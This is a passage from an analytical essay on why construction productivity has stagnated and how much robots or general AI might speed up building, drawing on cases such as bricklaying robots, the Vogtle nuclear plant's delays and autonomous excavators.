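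Preparation can cancel out even that gain. On one of the SAM jobs Potter describes, the robot's platform was too heavy for an unbraced wall, which slowed the whole project. On another, the masons changed the brick size and somebody had to redo the robot's map. Monumental had a similar problem when a customer chose pitch-black bricks, which its vision model could not recognise. Wessling (2026), in *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction*, reports that the engineers had a few weeks to retrain it. Salar al Khafaji, one of Monumental's founders, also told her that good robots make no difference if the bricks have not arrived.

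He estimates that only 10% of the company's technology is specific to bricklaying, and the rest is about running robots on a building site. That would make the next task cheaper to add. Monumental's robots only lay bricks so far, but the company estimates that picking up, holding and placing things, including window frames and roof parts, makes up about a third of all activity on a site. If robots did all of it, the same number of workers could build 1.5 times as fast, a far bigger gain than from automating bricklaying alone.

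### Half a century of falling productivity

The whole American construction industry, like bricklaying, has had trouble turning better tools into more buildings. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, calculates that labour productivity in US construction was about the same in 2023 as in 1948, while productivity across the economy more than tripled. Construction productivity rose until around 1970 and then fell. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2023) examines this decline. In the raw official data, value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, according to a summary quoted in a Slashdot post of the same title.

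Many economists have suspected that the statistics understate productivity growth in construction. To measure output, statisticians divide spending by a price index. If spending per worker and the index both double, measured output per worker stays flat. But if prices really rose by only 50%, and the rest of the increase in spending paid for better insulation and wiring, output per worker rose by a third. This kind of error is easy to make because buildings differ so much.

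Even in the 2022 draft of their paper, Goolsbee and Syverson thought mismeasurement was probably not the only cause. They checked the trend against physical counts of housing, which do not depend on a price index, and found that productivity was falling or at best flat. Counts of homes can still miss quality unrelated to size, so this check weakens the mismeasurement objection but does not rule it out. Even flat productivity would be a poor result. NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* notes that American carmakers went from 4.8 cars per worker in 1939 to about 25 in 2020, while productivity in housebuilding is close to its level in the 1930s.

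Evidence on single tasks is mixed. *Evaluation of field labor and management productivity in the USA construction industry* (2023) reports that most measures of the whole industry show a decline, while studies of individual tasks show gains. Vereen, Rasdorf and Hummer disagree in part, since their index, built from a standard cost manual's figures for typical activities, fell from 1990 to 2008. If the tasks did get faster, the losses must come from elsewhere, such as waiting between tasks, more supervision, or new requirements that add work to every building. More machines for single tasks would then keep producing local gains that are offset by these losses. General AI would do better only if it also took over the coordination or made the added work take much less labor.

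Goolsbee and Syverson found two other problems. Builders have become less efficient at turning materials into finished work, which a labour-saving robot does little to fix. States with more productive builders also have not gained a larger share of the country's construction, whereas in most industries efficient producers grow at the expense of others. State shares are only a rough test of this, because houses can't be shipped between states. Still, if good methods spread slowly, a contractor with an excellent robot may stay small. An AI that anyone could hire by the hour might spread faster, and so might a narrow service sold by the wall, like Monumental's.

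D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, blame the stagnation on land-use rules. They argue that local rules have made large housing developments harder to get approved since about 1970, so builders do many small projects. In their account, this keeps firms small and gives them little reason to invest in methods that pay off only at high volume, whereas rules that simply kept competitors out would leave a few large firms.

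Several facts fit this account. The share of new houses in large developments has fallen (Harvard Gazette, 2025), and small builders are less productive, especially where rules are strict. Patents per employee rose sharply in manufacturing after 1970 but fell in construction. Manufacturers spend a share of revenue on research at least ten times that of construction firms, according to the Cato Institute's *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues estimate that American housebuilding would be about 60% more productive if its firms were as large as typical manufacturers.

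That estimate assumes that half of the link between size and productivity is causal. Builders also grow because they are productive, and nobody knows how much of the link this explains. The problem is not only American. Construction Briefing quotes McKinsey's estimate that construction productivity worldwide grew by 0.4% a year from 2000 to 2022, across countries with very different planning laws. Land-use rules probably account for part of the American decline, but something about building itself seems to slow productivity growth nearly everywhere.

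On this explanation, narrow automation fails because builders work at too small a scale. A builder who puts up twelve houses a year, each on a different street, will never recover the price of a Hadrian robot. General AI might be profitable even for that builder, if it cost little enough to set up. But narrow machines would also be profitable if builders were allowed to put a thousand similar houses on one site, which would require a change in the law but no new technology.

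### Moving the house into a factory

Factory-built housing changes the building to suit the machines. In a factory, a machine nails standard timber panels on a level table, so it doesn't have to cope with mud and crooked walls. The best-known recent attempt was Katerra, founded in California in 2015, where Potter had been an engineer. It raised around $2 billion, much of it from the Japanese investor SoftBank, to design apartment blocks, make their parts and construct the buildings. It bought architects and contractors, built factories and took on many kinds of project at once. Its projects ran late and over budget, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 2021.

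A factory costs money even when it has no orders. Suppose one costs $20 million a year to keep open and saves $20,000 on each apartment. It needs to make 1,000 apartments a year to break even, and if a slump cuts that to 500, it loses $10 million. An ordinary contractor in the same slump can cut its costs by not hiring subcontractors. Katerra's products also kept changing, so it never got far with repeating any of them.

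In Sweden, by contrast, most new detached houses come from factories, usually as timber panels or complete room-sized boxes. The firms grew over decades and mostly kept to a few building systems, and long winters made indoor work attractive. Japan's Sekisui Heim has made steel-framed room modules since 1971 and can usually assemble a house's modules on a finished foundation in a day. Japanese manufacturers also benefit from steady demand, because owners often replace a house after a few decades. These Swedish and Japanese companies decided what to build first and automated its production gradually, whereas Katerra tried to develop the product, the factories and the market at the same time.

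Japan's factory-built housing industry has had lasting success without making construction several times faster. Foundations, utility connections and permits are still handled locally, and finishing can take weeks after the modules arrive. The houses generally cost more than ordinary timber ones, and buyers choose them largely for quality and earthquake resistance. They make up only about one in eight new Japanese homes.

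Some newer firms are trying to lower the fixed cost. The American company Reframe Systems builds homes in small robotic factories, which need fewer orders to stay open than Katerra's did. Small Caps reported that FBR has a non-binding plan with two partners to combine walls built by Hadrian with factory-made cores containing a house's services. FBR hopes to build about 200 homes this way in 12 months. The robot would build the simple part of the house, and the pipes, which are hard to automate on site, would be installed in a factory.

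### Would a robot for every trade escape these obstacles?

Suppose someone built a robot with general AI that could do any job on a house as well as a person. It could lay the corners, fix the ties and then start on the roof. The table shows how well it would handle the problems that have held back bricklaying machines.

| Obstacle | Would the robot remove it? |
|---|---|
| Corners, ties, joints and reinforcement | Yes |
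| Unfamiliar bricks or a wall that differs from the drawing | Yes, if it adapts as quickly as a mason |
| Too few similar walls to repay the set-up cost | Mostly, since it moves on to other work |
| The next trade has not arrived | Mostly, since it can do that trade too |
| Late bricks | No |
| Concrete that has to harden | No |
| Inspections and planning permission | No |

Human crews can already do everything in the first four rows if the builder uses enough workers. Vernon's *Rapid Construction Techniques* describes a competition in the early 1980s in which workers built a standard timber-framed house on site, to code, in under three hours. He concludes that the normal pace of housebuilding depends much more on economics than on technique.

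The invented house from earlier shows why. If its 300 person-days of work are spread over 150 working days, an average of two people are on the site each day. Twenty people could do the same work in 15 days if materials and inspectors were always ready. Builders rarely do this because paying plumbers and roofers to wait their turn costs more than leaving the site empty.

A robot that cost as much per hour as a mason would cost just as much to keep waiting. General AI "at a competitive cost" would therefore relieve a shortage of workers, but it would not by itself lead builders to finish each house ten times as fast. For that, robots would have to be so much cheaper than people that builders could afford to leave twenty of them idle on a plot between jobs. The delays in the last three rows would then take up most of the schedule.

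A team from all the trades also spent months planning the three-hour house. For a single house, that planning costs far more than it saves. Existing general-purpose models might make it cheaper without any robot, and a builder putting up a thousand identical houses would need to do it only once.

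## Nuclear power plants and where their labour goes

Planning matters even more at a nuclear power station than on a housing site. Vogtle 3 and 4, a pair of reactors in Georgia, involved more than 200,000 tasks that had to happen in a set order, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. They went into service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. If the site had too few workers, the shortage is a reason to want machines that can replace them. But if workers were waiting for drawings, robots would have had to wait for them too.

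### Why American reactors became more expensive

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues used five decades of American data to compare the costs of 107 plants, excluding interest and inflation, with the total nuclear capacity built by the time each was built. Each time that capacity doubled, the cost per unit of power rose by about 115%. An average over many designs could hide savings from repeating one, so they also examined each of the four standard designs that American utilities had built most. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Plants of the same design still differed in detail, which may explain part of the rise.

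Official cost estimates for one type of Westinghouse plant rose between 1976 and 1987, although the modelled reactor was the same in both years. In a comparison of 61 cost items, indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase. These include engineering, purchasing, scheduling, site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes.

*Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reproduces a 1980 government breakdown in which indirect costs were about a third of the total. It also cites an engineering firm's estimate that labour costs rose by 18.7% a year from 1976 to 1988, while material costs rose by 7.7%. More than half of the labour cost went on engineers, supervisors, inspectors and other professionals. Robots that did all the manual work would have left most of those salaries in place.

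Eash-Gates and colleagues then looked closely at the containment, the airtight steel and concrete building around the reactor. They calculated the labour cost of each cubic metre of material as the hourly wage divided by the volume a worker places in an hour. Between 1976 and 1987 that volume fell by 40% for steel and 50% for concrete, so the same structure took 1.7 times as many hours of steelwork and twice as many hours of concreting. Productivity in construction as a whole fell far more slowly.

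After 1987 the main cause was a new design. In Westinghouse's AP1000, the reactor at Vogtle, air flowing between a steel shell and a separate concrete wall cools the reactor after an accident. The two layers no longer support each other, and the steel is five times as thick as before. To keep the cost down, crews would have had to place steel about ten times as fast.

The containment made up only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so these results may not hold for the rest of the plant. The study attributes roughly 30% of the containment's cost increase to safety requirements that interfered directly with the work. The Institute for Progress applies that figure to whole plants, which goes beyond the evidence. Dividing the increase among causes also takes judgement, because a rule change, a late inspection or bad planning can leave a crew idle, and often all three contribute.

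Eash-Gates and colleagues also estimated that machines for concrete and formwork, together with better planning of steel deliveries, would make the containment 34% cheaper, after counting the cost of the equipment. That would cut the cost of the whole plant by little more than 1%, if the containment's share of the cost has stayed the same. Concrete and structural work makes up 30–50% of the plant's cost, so the same 34% saving on all of it would cut the total by 10–17%. By comparison, American plants begun after 1970 cost on average 241% more than planned.

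The AP1000 design already moved some of this work into factories. Its concrete walls use prefabricated steel modules, which need less formwork and less tying of reinforcement on site. But crews at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, a similar project in South Carolina, took three to four times as long per unit to place steel as the industry's cost guidelines assumed, and eight to thirteen times as long to place concrete. The modules still needed welding, pipes and cables, and they required extra quality checks that many workers weren't trained for.

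The factory also lost most of its expected orders. Seven sites had applied to build 14 of these reactors, and the cost estimates assumed that all of them would share the engineering and the module plant. In the end only Vogtle's two remained, according to Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), which consultants wrote for staff of Georgia's utility regulator. By the break-even rule, a set-up cost that made sense for 14 reactors may be far too high for two.

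### What workers do all week

Contractors often measure how workers spend their time by sampling. An observer notes at chosen moments whether each worker is building, doing supporting work or waiting, and the proportion of notes in each category gives an estimate of the proportion of the day spent on it. The method dates from the 1920s, and ENR's *Don't Blame the Workers* describes a newer version with seven categories, including travel, waiting and handling materials.

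Vogtle's contractor commissioned a similar five-week field study in 2016. The public version omits the percentages, according to ENR's *Plan to Accelerate Georgia Nuclear Power Project Failed Badly*, but the consultant's follow-up visit in early 2017 still found a lot of idle time, late starts and early finishes. The study apparently did not count waiting for materials, tools or approvals as idle time, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported, so the total time lost was probably larger.

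The best public numbers are much older and come from surveys rather than observation. Borcherding and Garner (1981), in *Work Force Motivation and Productivity on Large Jobs*, questioned more than 1,300 craft workers and foremen at eleven power plant projects and a nuclear processing facility. On average, each worker lost 23.14 hours a week to missing materials and tools, crowded work areas, interference from other crews, late inspections and waiting for instructions. Redoing work took another 5.70 hours. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 11.16 hours, or 28%, for everything else.

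Workers have a reason to blame their managers for delays and may remember the delays as worse than they were, but their foremen gave a similar account. In group interviews for *Motivating Foremen on Large Construction Projects* (1980), 35 foremen from five nuclear sites said their most frequent problem was waiting for decisions, especially from engineers.

The table uses the survey's averages to compare faster work with better organisation. It assumes that all the remaining 11.16 hours are hands-on work, which favours the robots, and that each job has the same delays and mistakes as before, except in rows that change them.

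| Change | Hours for what took 40 | Pace with the same workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on work takes half the time | 34.4 | 1.16 times |
| No work needs redoing | 34.3 | 1.17 times |
| Hands-on work takes no time at all | 28.8 | 1.39 times |
| Delays fall by half | 28.4 | 1.41 times |
| Delays fall by half and no work needs redoing | 22.7 | 1.76 times |

On such a site, halving the delays would help slightly more than doing all the building instantly. Even a robot with general AI would have to wait for a missing valve. AI might do more by deciding where workers should go next and what they will need there, which is how the research group Forethought expects AI to raise human workers' output before robots replace them.

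### How Vogtle 3 and 4 fell seven years behind

Construction began in 2009. The U.S. Energy Information Administration gives the original cost estimate as $14 billion. Westinghouse designed the reactors and agreed to build them at a largely fixed price, but it went bankrupt in March 2017. Southern Nuclear, a sister company of the main owner, Georgia Power, took over the site. The table shows when the owners and monitors expected the reactors to enter service.

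| Forecast | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original contract, 2008 | April 2016 | April 2017 |
| Dates the state approved in January 2018 | November 2021 | November 2022 |
| Monitors' estimate, June 2018 | March 2023 | March 2024 |
| Actual | July 2023 | April 2024 |

The project was far behind schedule before the bankruptcy. In early 2016 a new contractor, Fluor, planned to be completing 2.3% of the project a month by the end of that year. Over the second half of 2016 it averaged 0.7%, according to ENR. Four activities on the critical path slipped by an average of 325 days in the year to April 2017. One slipped by 396 days, so its expected completion was further away at the end of the year than at the start. In mid-2017 the monitors put the whole project at 32% complete, which left another eight years of work at 0.7% a month.

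Plant Vogtle was short of workers. ENR's *Plant Vogtle Needs Hundreds More Craft Workers to Meet Schedule* reported the monitors' estimate that the builder, Bechtel, needed about 400 more electricians and 700 more pipefitters to meet the owners' target dates. Some 9,000 people worked on the site at its peak, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, about as many as at the Abilene data centre. The missing 1,100 were about 12% of Vogtle's peak workforce. If Vogtle's crews lost time as the crews in the 1981 survey did, eliminating rework would have added more output than hiring all 1,100.

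The Vogtle Monitoring Group found that the site could not keep its workers busy. Crews need work packages, which contain the drawings, instructions and quality checks for each job. Southern Nuclear wanted enough packages ready for 13 weeks of work but never had more than three to six weeks' worth. It kept hiring anyway, and visitors could see idle workers on any day of the week. A manager from the electricians' union told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that packages and materials arrived late and that workers often lacked the information they needed. The company said the problems were isolated and involved a very small number of workers. Absenteeism was four times the industry norm, so late packages don't explain all the lost time.

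Attempts to save time also created more work. To begin testing early, crews sometimes pulled a single cable to one component and left the other cables for later. When they pulled the rest, they often damaged the first cable and had to reopen sealed wall openings. Over 60% of component tests failed, but the schedule allowed no time for rework.

The most damaging mistakes concerned the electrical standard IEEE 384, which requires enough separation between safety circuits that one accident cannot disable them all. Even an ordinary cable tray can violate the standard if an earthquake could drop it onto safety equipment. Southern Nuclear had not trained enough engineers, electricians and inspectors in the standard. It also counted work as finished before anyone had inspected it, so many of the faults went unnoticed until near the end, when other equipment was in the way.

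By March 2022, more than 25,000 electrical inspection reports were incomplete. Hot functional testing, in which engineers bring the plant to working temperature and pressure without nuclear fuel, normally begins about six months before fuel loading, but at Unit 3 it began 18 months before. Over roughly a year from January 2021, the owners spent $2.6 billion, yet the estimated cost of finishing rose by $0.2 billion because crews found faults faster than they completed work.

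The consultants wrote their report for a dispute over how much of the bill customers should pay, and their criticism supported the customers' side. Apart from the effects of the pandemic, they attribute nearly all of the roughly $4 billion overrun after 2018 to poor management. About $1.7 billion of this is the overhead cost of the extra months. The other $2.3 billion is mainly what remained of an earlier cost increase after they subtracted delay costs, so it does not measure wasted hours.

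Their evidence about delays is harder to interpret. In 2018 the same consultants predicted that the reactors would open 16 months later than the approved dates. One reactor opened four months after its predicted date and the other one month after. The company estimated that the pandemic delayed the work by up to four months. So the bad practices of 2019 to 2022 may have wasted a great deal of money without adding much to the delay that the consultants already expected. But the prediction was based partly on how slowly crews were working in 2018, so better management could still have opened the reactors earlier than predicted.

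Unit 4 suggests that it could. Southern Nuclear corrected many of its earlier mistakes there, and hot functional testing took 42 days, down from 94 on the first attempt, according to The Advance. Human crews made this improvement on the same site and with the same design.

A shortage of workers is also connected to poor use of them. The Energy Department's *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff June webinar* (2023) lists an incomplete design and a shortage of experienced labour among the root causes of such overruns, and low productivity and absenteeism among the later symptoms. According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the department's 2024 report, Vogtle had trained more than 30,000 workers and the AP1000 design was now complete. The next pair of AP1000 reactors should therefore be quicker to build if someone orders it before those workers move on. The United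 States had no commercial reactors under construction when Vogtle's Unit 4 opened.

### The same reactors built elsewhere

France and China both built the EPR, a large reactor designed in Europe. Work on Flamanville 3 in France began in 2007 and was supposed to take five years, but the reactor did not reach the grid until December 2024, according to BCG's *What's Holding Back Nuclear in the West*. Taishan 1 in southern China took nine years, from 2009 to 2018. Power Magazine cites a 2019 study that put construction costs at €7,575 per kilowatt for Flamanville and €2,900 for the two reactors at Taishan.

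The United Arab Emirates had no nuclear industry when it announced its interest in one. According to BCG, its first reactor, Barakah 1, began commercial operation about 12 years later. A Korean company led the work. David Petti, who contributed to a large MIT study of nuclear costs, says in McMahon's *3 Reasons Nuclear Power Plants Are More Expensive in the West* that plants in Korea, China and the Emirates cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, compared with more than $8,000 in the West.

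None of these countries had general AI, so human crews can build faster than they did on the West's most delayed projects. If the United States could build a plant in nine years, as at Taishan, instead of seventeen, as at Flamanville, it would build almost twice as fast without any new machines.

China's advantage was smaller with the AP1000. The first one in China, Sanmen 1, took more than nine years from first concrete to commercial operation in 2018, while Vogtle 3 took a little over ten. Chinese crews had the same trouble with a design that nobody had built before. China's advantage seems to come largely from repetition, as the same companies and suppliers build one reactor after another. Eash-Gates and colleagues mention shorter schedules where one engineering company had led projects in several countries.

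Experts disagree about the role of regulation. Petti and his colleagues blame the difference mainly on design and project management. The Institute for Progress puts more weight on changes in safety rules and on the paperwork for nuclear-grade parts. It notes that new requirements arrived while manufacturers were making large components for Flamanville. These explanations overlap, because a rule that changes halfway through a project leads to redesign, idle crews and rework, which look like bad management.

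The comparison cannot show how much AI would add to a well-run project, because wages are lower in China, builders there can bring in more people, and independent auditors have rarely checked the cost figures. Another country also cannot simply copy China's twenty years of steady orders. A supporter of general AI could reply that it would supply the expertise of the experienced planners and engineers America lacks, without twenty years of building. That is plausible for knowledge that exists in documents, but an AI that has never built an AP1000 would also need records of what went wrong at earlier plants of that design.

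### AI for licences, work packages and schedules

Many of the problems at Vogtle involved mental work, and existing general-purpose models are better at mental work than at welding. The Institute for Progress describes a work package for concrete at V.C. Summer that filled three volumes: one for safety and quality forms, one for drawings and one for design changes. In some packages, the changes took up twice as much space as the drawings. At Diablo Canyon, an older plant in California, when a pipe blocked another part, workers could not move it until an engineer had assessed the clash, drawn the change and got it approved. This took days or weeks, and there were thousands of such cases. Meanwhile, the crew moved to another job and later had to set up again.

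A model could spare the crew that move if it found the right drawings and proposed a change within an hour, and an engineer checked the change the same day. This would not require a robot or general AI. Operating plants have similar work to automate. Faults, upgrades and routine maintenance generate thousands of work requests a year at a plant, and each passes through several departments under strict procedures (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024). But a construction site may lack the accurate drawings and years of maintenance records that an operating plant has.

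Several organisations announced tools for new reactors in 2025. Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft began work on a program that drafts the engineering and safety reports needed for a licence. People then check and correct the drafts. Westinghouse and Google reported a successful trial of AI to generate and improve work packages for building AP1000 modules. The Nuclear Company, a start-up that wants to build reactors in series, agreed to pay the software firm Palantir about $100 million over five years for a system that tracks schedules, parts and documents.

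These announcements were about what the tools could produce, and nobody had yet finished a reactor with them. Saving drafting hours would not be enough to show that the tools are useful either, because a reviewer may take longer to find an error in a fluent draft than in a clumsy one. A convincing test would compare two similar batches of work packages and count the drafting time, the corrections and the hours crews spent waiting.

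While both Vogtle units were unfinished, each month of delay cost about $100 million in overheads alone. The Nuclear Company planned to pay Palantir about the same amount over five years. A tool at that price would pay for itself if it shortened such a project by one month, even if it saved no labour.

Scheduling may be the hardest of these jobs to improve with better software. Southern Nuclear already used Primavera, a standard program for large projects, which can calculate a realistic finish date from the hours each task needs. But the company entered hours only for craft workers, and only for broad groups of tasks. It also fixed thousands of dates by hand instead of letting the program derive them from the order of the work. In April 2019 it reported that the project was 77% complete, but the figure was 58% by the monitors' method.

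The monitors, by contrast, predicted the actual dates to within a few months after a three-month review with limited information. The owners had good advice and chose not to follow it. A more capable AI would have helped only if the owners had believed it, or if the regulator had given it the same data and acted on its answer.

### Approvals and the critical path

Faster drafting of licence applications shortens a project only slightly. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to write an application, the regulator takes 18 to review it, and construction takes 90. If a model reduces the writing to three months, the total falls from 120 months to 111, which makes the project 1.08 times as fast. If the developer needs those nine months anyway to arrange finance or order heavy components, the project finishes no sooner.

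The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, could also use AI to search old decisions and check applications for gaps. Without such tools, its staff might just have more pages to read. A presidential order in May 2025 required the commission to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months, which may shorten reviews more than any software. But an applicant that gets its licence quickly could still lose years in construction if its design is incomplete, as happened at Vogtle.

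Faster paperwork during construction could save more time. At Unit 3, fuel loading came 12 months later after the hot test than normal, a delay as long as the developer in the example needs to write the whole application. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported one monitor's estimate that the backlog of inspection reports delayed completion by several months. A model could have sorted the 25,000 unfinished reports, found missing records and identified which reports were holding up the next system. But many of the inspections revealed cables that were too close together, and workers had to move them. Software that checked the cable routes against the standard before installation would have prevented more of the delay. That is a narrow task, although it requires a complete and accurate design.

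Some approvals require legal authority, which extra effort cannot replace. A reactor like Vogtle's may load fuel only after the commission confirms that the plant meets a long list of acceptance criteria in its licence. Each new plant also needs an environmental review, a requirement that goes back to a court case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. Georgia's elected utility commissioners had to decide whether the project should continue after the bankruptcy, and later how much customers should pay for it. AI could prepare the evidence for all of these decisions, but it could not make them unless the law changed, even if it understood reactors better than the commissioners did.

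Other approvals require judgement about the work itself. Craft workers in an older study complained that inspectors interpreted the same plans and codes differently, so crews had to remove and reinstall work. A model could give everyone the same interpretation before the work starts. But if a weld falls slightly short of the drawing, an engineer still has to decide whether it is safe to leave, and take responsibility for the decision. The hot test also takes time however quickly the paperwork is done, because engineers have to heat the whole plant, bring it up to pressure and watch how it behaves. This took six weeks at Unit 4, even with a crew that had done it before.

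## Excavators and general-purpose robots on building sites

The machines used at Naruse Dam, on solar farms and for bricklaying each do one job that engineers had to prepare them for. Earthmoving shows what more general control would add, because engineers have tried to run similar heavy machines with fixed routes, then planning programs, and now models trained on data.

### Driverless trucks on mapped roads

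The mining company Rio Tinto began trials of driverless trucks in 2008 in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia. Rio Tinto says the trucks follow GPS courses that staff define in advance, and that a central system tracks the position, speed and direction of every vehicle. Lasers and radars at both ends of each truck detect obstacles, such as a rock that has fallen off the truck in front. Staff in Perth, about 1,500 km away, monitor the fleet. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes a couple of trucks stopping only because the road was rough.

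Rio Tinto estimated that each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a conventional one, and that loading and hauling cost around 15% less per unit. For a truck that would otherwise run 6,000 hours a year, 700 more is a 12% gain. The company also attributed no injuries to the trucks. These gains are worthwhile for a mine, but they come nowhere near doubling its pace. Nine years after the trials began, the driverless fleet moved about a quarter of the material in the company's Pilbara mines.

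Mines suit these trucks unusually well. Herman Herman, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that mines were easier than public roads because they were "already highly regulated". The owner decides who may enter, and the trucks repeat the same trips for years. Suppose preparing the roads and the control system costs $500,000 and each driverless trip saves $5. Twenty trucks making 30 trips a day each would recover the cost in less than six months. A building site that needs 35,000 truckloads in total would save only $175,000, which is less than the system costs.

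### Programs that dig

Digging is harder to automate than hauling because each scoop changes the ground the machine must dig next. *AES* (2020) describes an autonomous excavator that could load trucks about as well as an experienced operator. (AES stands for Autonomous Excavator System and is unrelated to the power company behind the Maximo robot.) The operator took 23.6 seconds to scoop, swing, dump and swing back. The autonomous excavator took 6% longer but picked up more with each scoop, so the two moved nearly the same amount per hour.

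Besides loading, digging a pit requires deciding where the excavator should stand and where the soil should go. In *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning*, Terenzi and Hutter (2023) divided these decisions among several programs. A user marks the shape of the pit on a map of the site. One program plans a sequence of positions from which the excavator can reach the whole pit, another decides where to move the soil around each position, and a third plans each scoop. Their machine completed what was then the largest documented autonomous excavation of a pit, taking about 30 seconds a scoop, similar to a human operator.

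Terenzi and Hutter work at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, where researchers also taught an excavator to build walls from boulders and broken concrete. This is a less repetitive job than laying bricks, because no two pieces have the same shape. The excavator, called HEAP, is a 12-tonne machine with a gripper in place of its bucket. Johns, Wermelinger and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous dry stone*, explain how it built the first wall:

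1. Workers spread the stones out on the ground. Laser scanners on the cab map the site, and software separates each stone from the ground around it.
2. The gripper lifts a stone and turns it in front of the scanners to make a detailed 3D model.
3. A planning program examines the top edge of the unfinished wall, especially low points between stones, and looks for scanned stones with a matching shape. This quick comparison typically reduces more than a million combinations to a few thousand.
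4. The program rejects placements that break masons' rules. For instance, a stone should not stand upright as a thin facing that could fall off.
5. The excavator places the best candidate. It then scans the wall again, because the stone may have settled, and plans the next placement from the wall as it actually stands.

Planning took about a minute per stone on a laptop. That first wall had 40 stones and was 3 m high. A second had 109 pieces averaging about a tonne, which the machine placed with a mean error of 12.8 cm, according to *HEAP* (2021). The largest wall, in a Swiss park, contains 938 pieces. It is 65.5 m long and up to 6 m high, according to *A framework for robotic excavation and dry stone construction using on-site materials* (2023).

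A skilled operator would still have built the wall faster. Equipment World's *Autonomous Excavator Builds Stone Retaining Wall (Video)* reports that the machine took 21 minutes per stone including scanning, or 12.2 without it, compared with 11 for a skilled operator. At those rates, 938 pieces would take the machine about 330 hours including scanning, and the operator about 170. A person also sat in the cab throughout the work in the park, drove the excavator from place to place, and dealt with stones that fell or settled badly, according to Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous excavator builds retaining wall*.

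The researchers' main aim was to reuse local stone and rubble that would otherwise need transport and processing, but the project also shows which parts of the set-up a second task can share. HEAP also shaped 665 square metres of terraces in the same park, using the same sensors and mapping but a different tool and planning program.

### Training a machine to dig

Learned control spares engineers from writing a rule for every kind of soil, but they still have to choose what the model practises. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025) compares its results with an earlier learned system that could dig continuously but had not learned to handle boulders. The new model learned to dig them out through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and repeats those that earn a higher score.

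In 40 trials on a real excavator, the new model succeeded 70% of the time. An operator with only about 300 hours of experience, or about two months of full-time work, succeeded 83% of the time. With so few trials, the gap could be chance. Both did best on small rocks in soft soil, with 90% success. On small rocks in hard soil, the model succeeded 50% of the time and the operator 80%. The operator remembered where a rock was when the bucket hid it, and moved to a better position when loose soil piled up. The model had trouble recovering in these conditions.

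| Task | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a truck, programmed | 25 seconds a scoop | 23.6 seconds |
| Digging a pit, programmed | About 30 seconds a scoop | Similar |
| Placing a stone, programmed | 12.2 minutes, or 21 with scanning | 11 minutes |
| Digging out a boulder, learned | 70% success | 83% success |

None of these machines is much faster than a person. They could speed up projects if fewer people could run more of them or run them for longer.

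### Empty cabs in Texas and Nevada

Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company founded in 2024 by former engineers from the robotaxi firm Waymo, now does this commercially. It fits ordinary excavators with a computer and sensors. The sensors include eight cameras, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Bedrock Robotics Excavator*. A site manager sets the plan, and a model trained on tens of thousands of hours in the field controls the digging.

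During a year of supervised tests, Bedrock Robotics' excavators loaded more than 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic metres) of earth and rock into trucks driven by people at a factory site in the American Southwest. ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* reports that the contractor, Sundt, had to move a total of about 700,000 cubic yards. A Sundt manager said Bedrock's excavators made up about 10% of the project's machine use. At their record pace, the builders of Naruse Dam placed as much material in six days as Bedrock's excavators loaded during the tests.

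Since mid-August 2026, Bedrock's excavators have done paid work with nobody in the cab. Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, describes the work as clearing earth, cutting and filling, and rough digging for foundations. If an excavator gets stuck, it sends a request for help to remote staff. It stops when a person comes too close. Construction Dive reports that it runs by itself only in approved conditions. Night work had not yet started.

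Bedrock says that its machines are approaching human productivity and that remote help is rare. Both claims come from the company, as The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* points out. The company has also quoted volumes of more than a million cubic yards, but these are totals for whole projects, and people may be doing most of the digging. "Rare" could mean once an hour or once a week. If each request takes five minutes and every machine sends one an hour, a helper can serve at most 12 machines, and fewer in practice because some requests will overlap. At one request a week, the same helper could serve hundreds.

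Dina (2026) reports in *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* that the company's number of customers had more than doubled since 2025. This is better evidence than a demonstration, since contractors are paying for the work, but they may pay to try a promising machine before it saves them anything.

Running an excavator without an operator saves only one worker in the crew. In a hypothetical crew of one excavator operator, five truck drivers and one bulldozer operator, six people could then do the work of seven, so the same workforce could move 1.17 times as much earth. If the trucks also ran without drivers and needed one supervisor, two people could do the work of seven, and the same workforce could move 3.5 times as much. Bedrock hopes to run excavators, bulldozers and trucks together. Kajima has already done this at Naruse with programs written for the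 purpose.

The effect on the schedule is smaller. Sundt's crew already worked 12 hours a day, seven days a week, so round-the-clock digging could at most double its pace. Groundworks take about five of the 33 or so months that a conventional 50 MW data centre needs for permits and construction. Halving that time would make the whole project 1.08 times as fast. A second human shift would have the same effect, if the contractor could find the workers.

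### Taking the same software to another site

The benefit of learned control is easier to see when a contractor moves to a new site or buys a different machine. Kajima sent a team of 15 to introduce its system at Naruse. Bedrock says it can fit its kit to an excavator in a day. But Bedrock's first operator-free machines were new ones that it had equipped and tested at its headquarters, so it had not yet shown that it could fit the kit that quickly to a contractor's own fleet.

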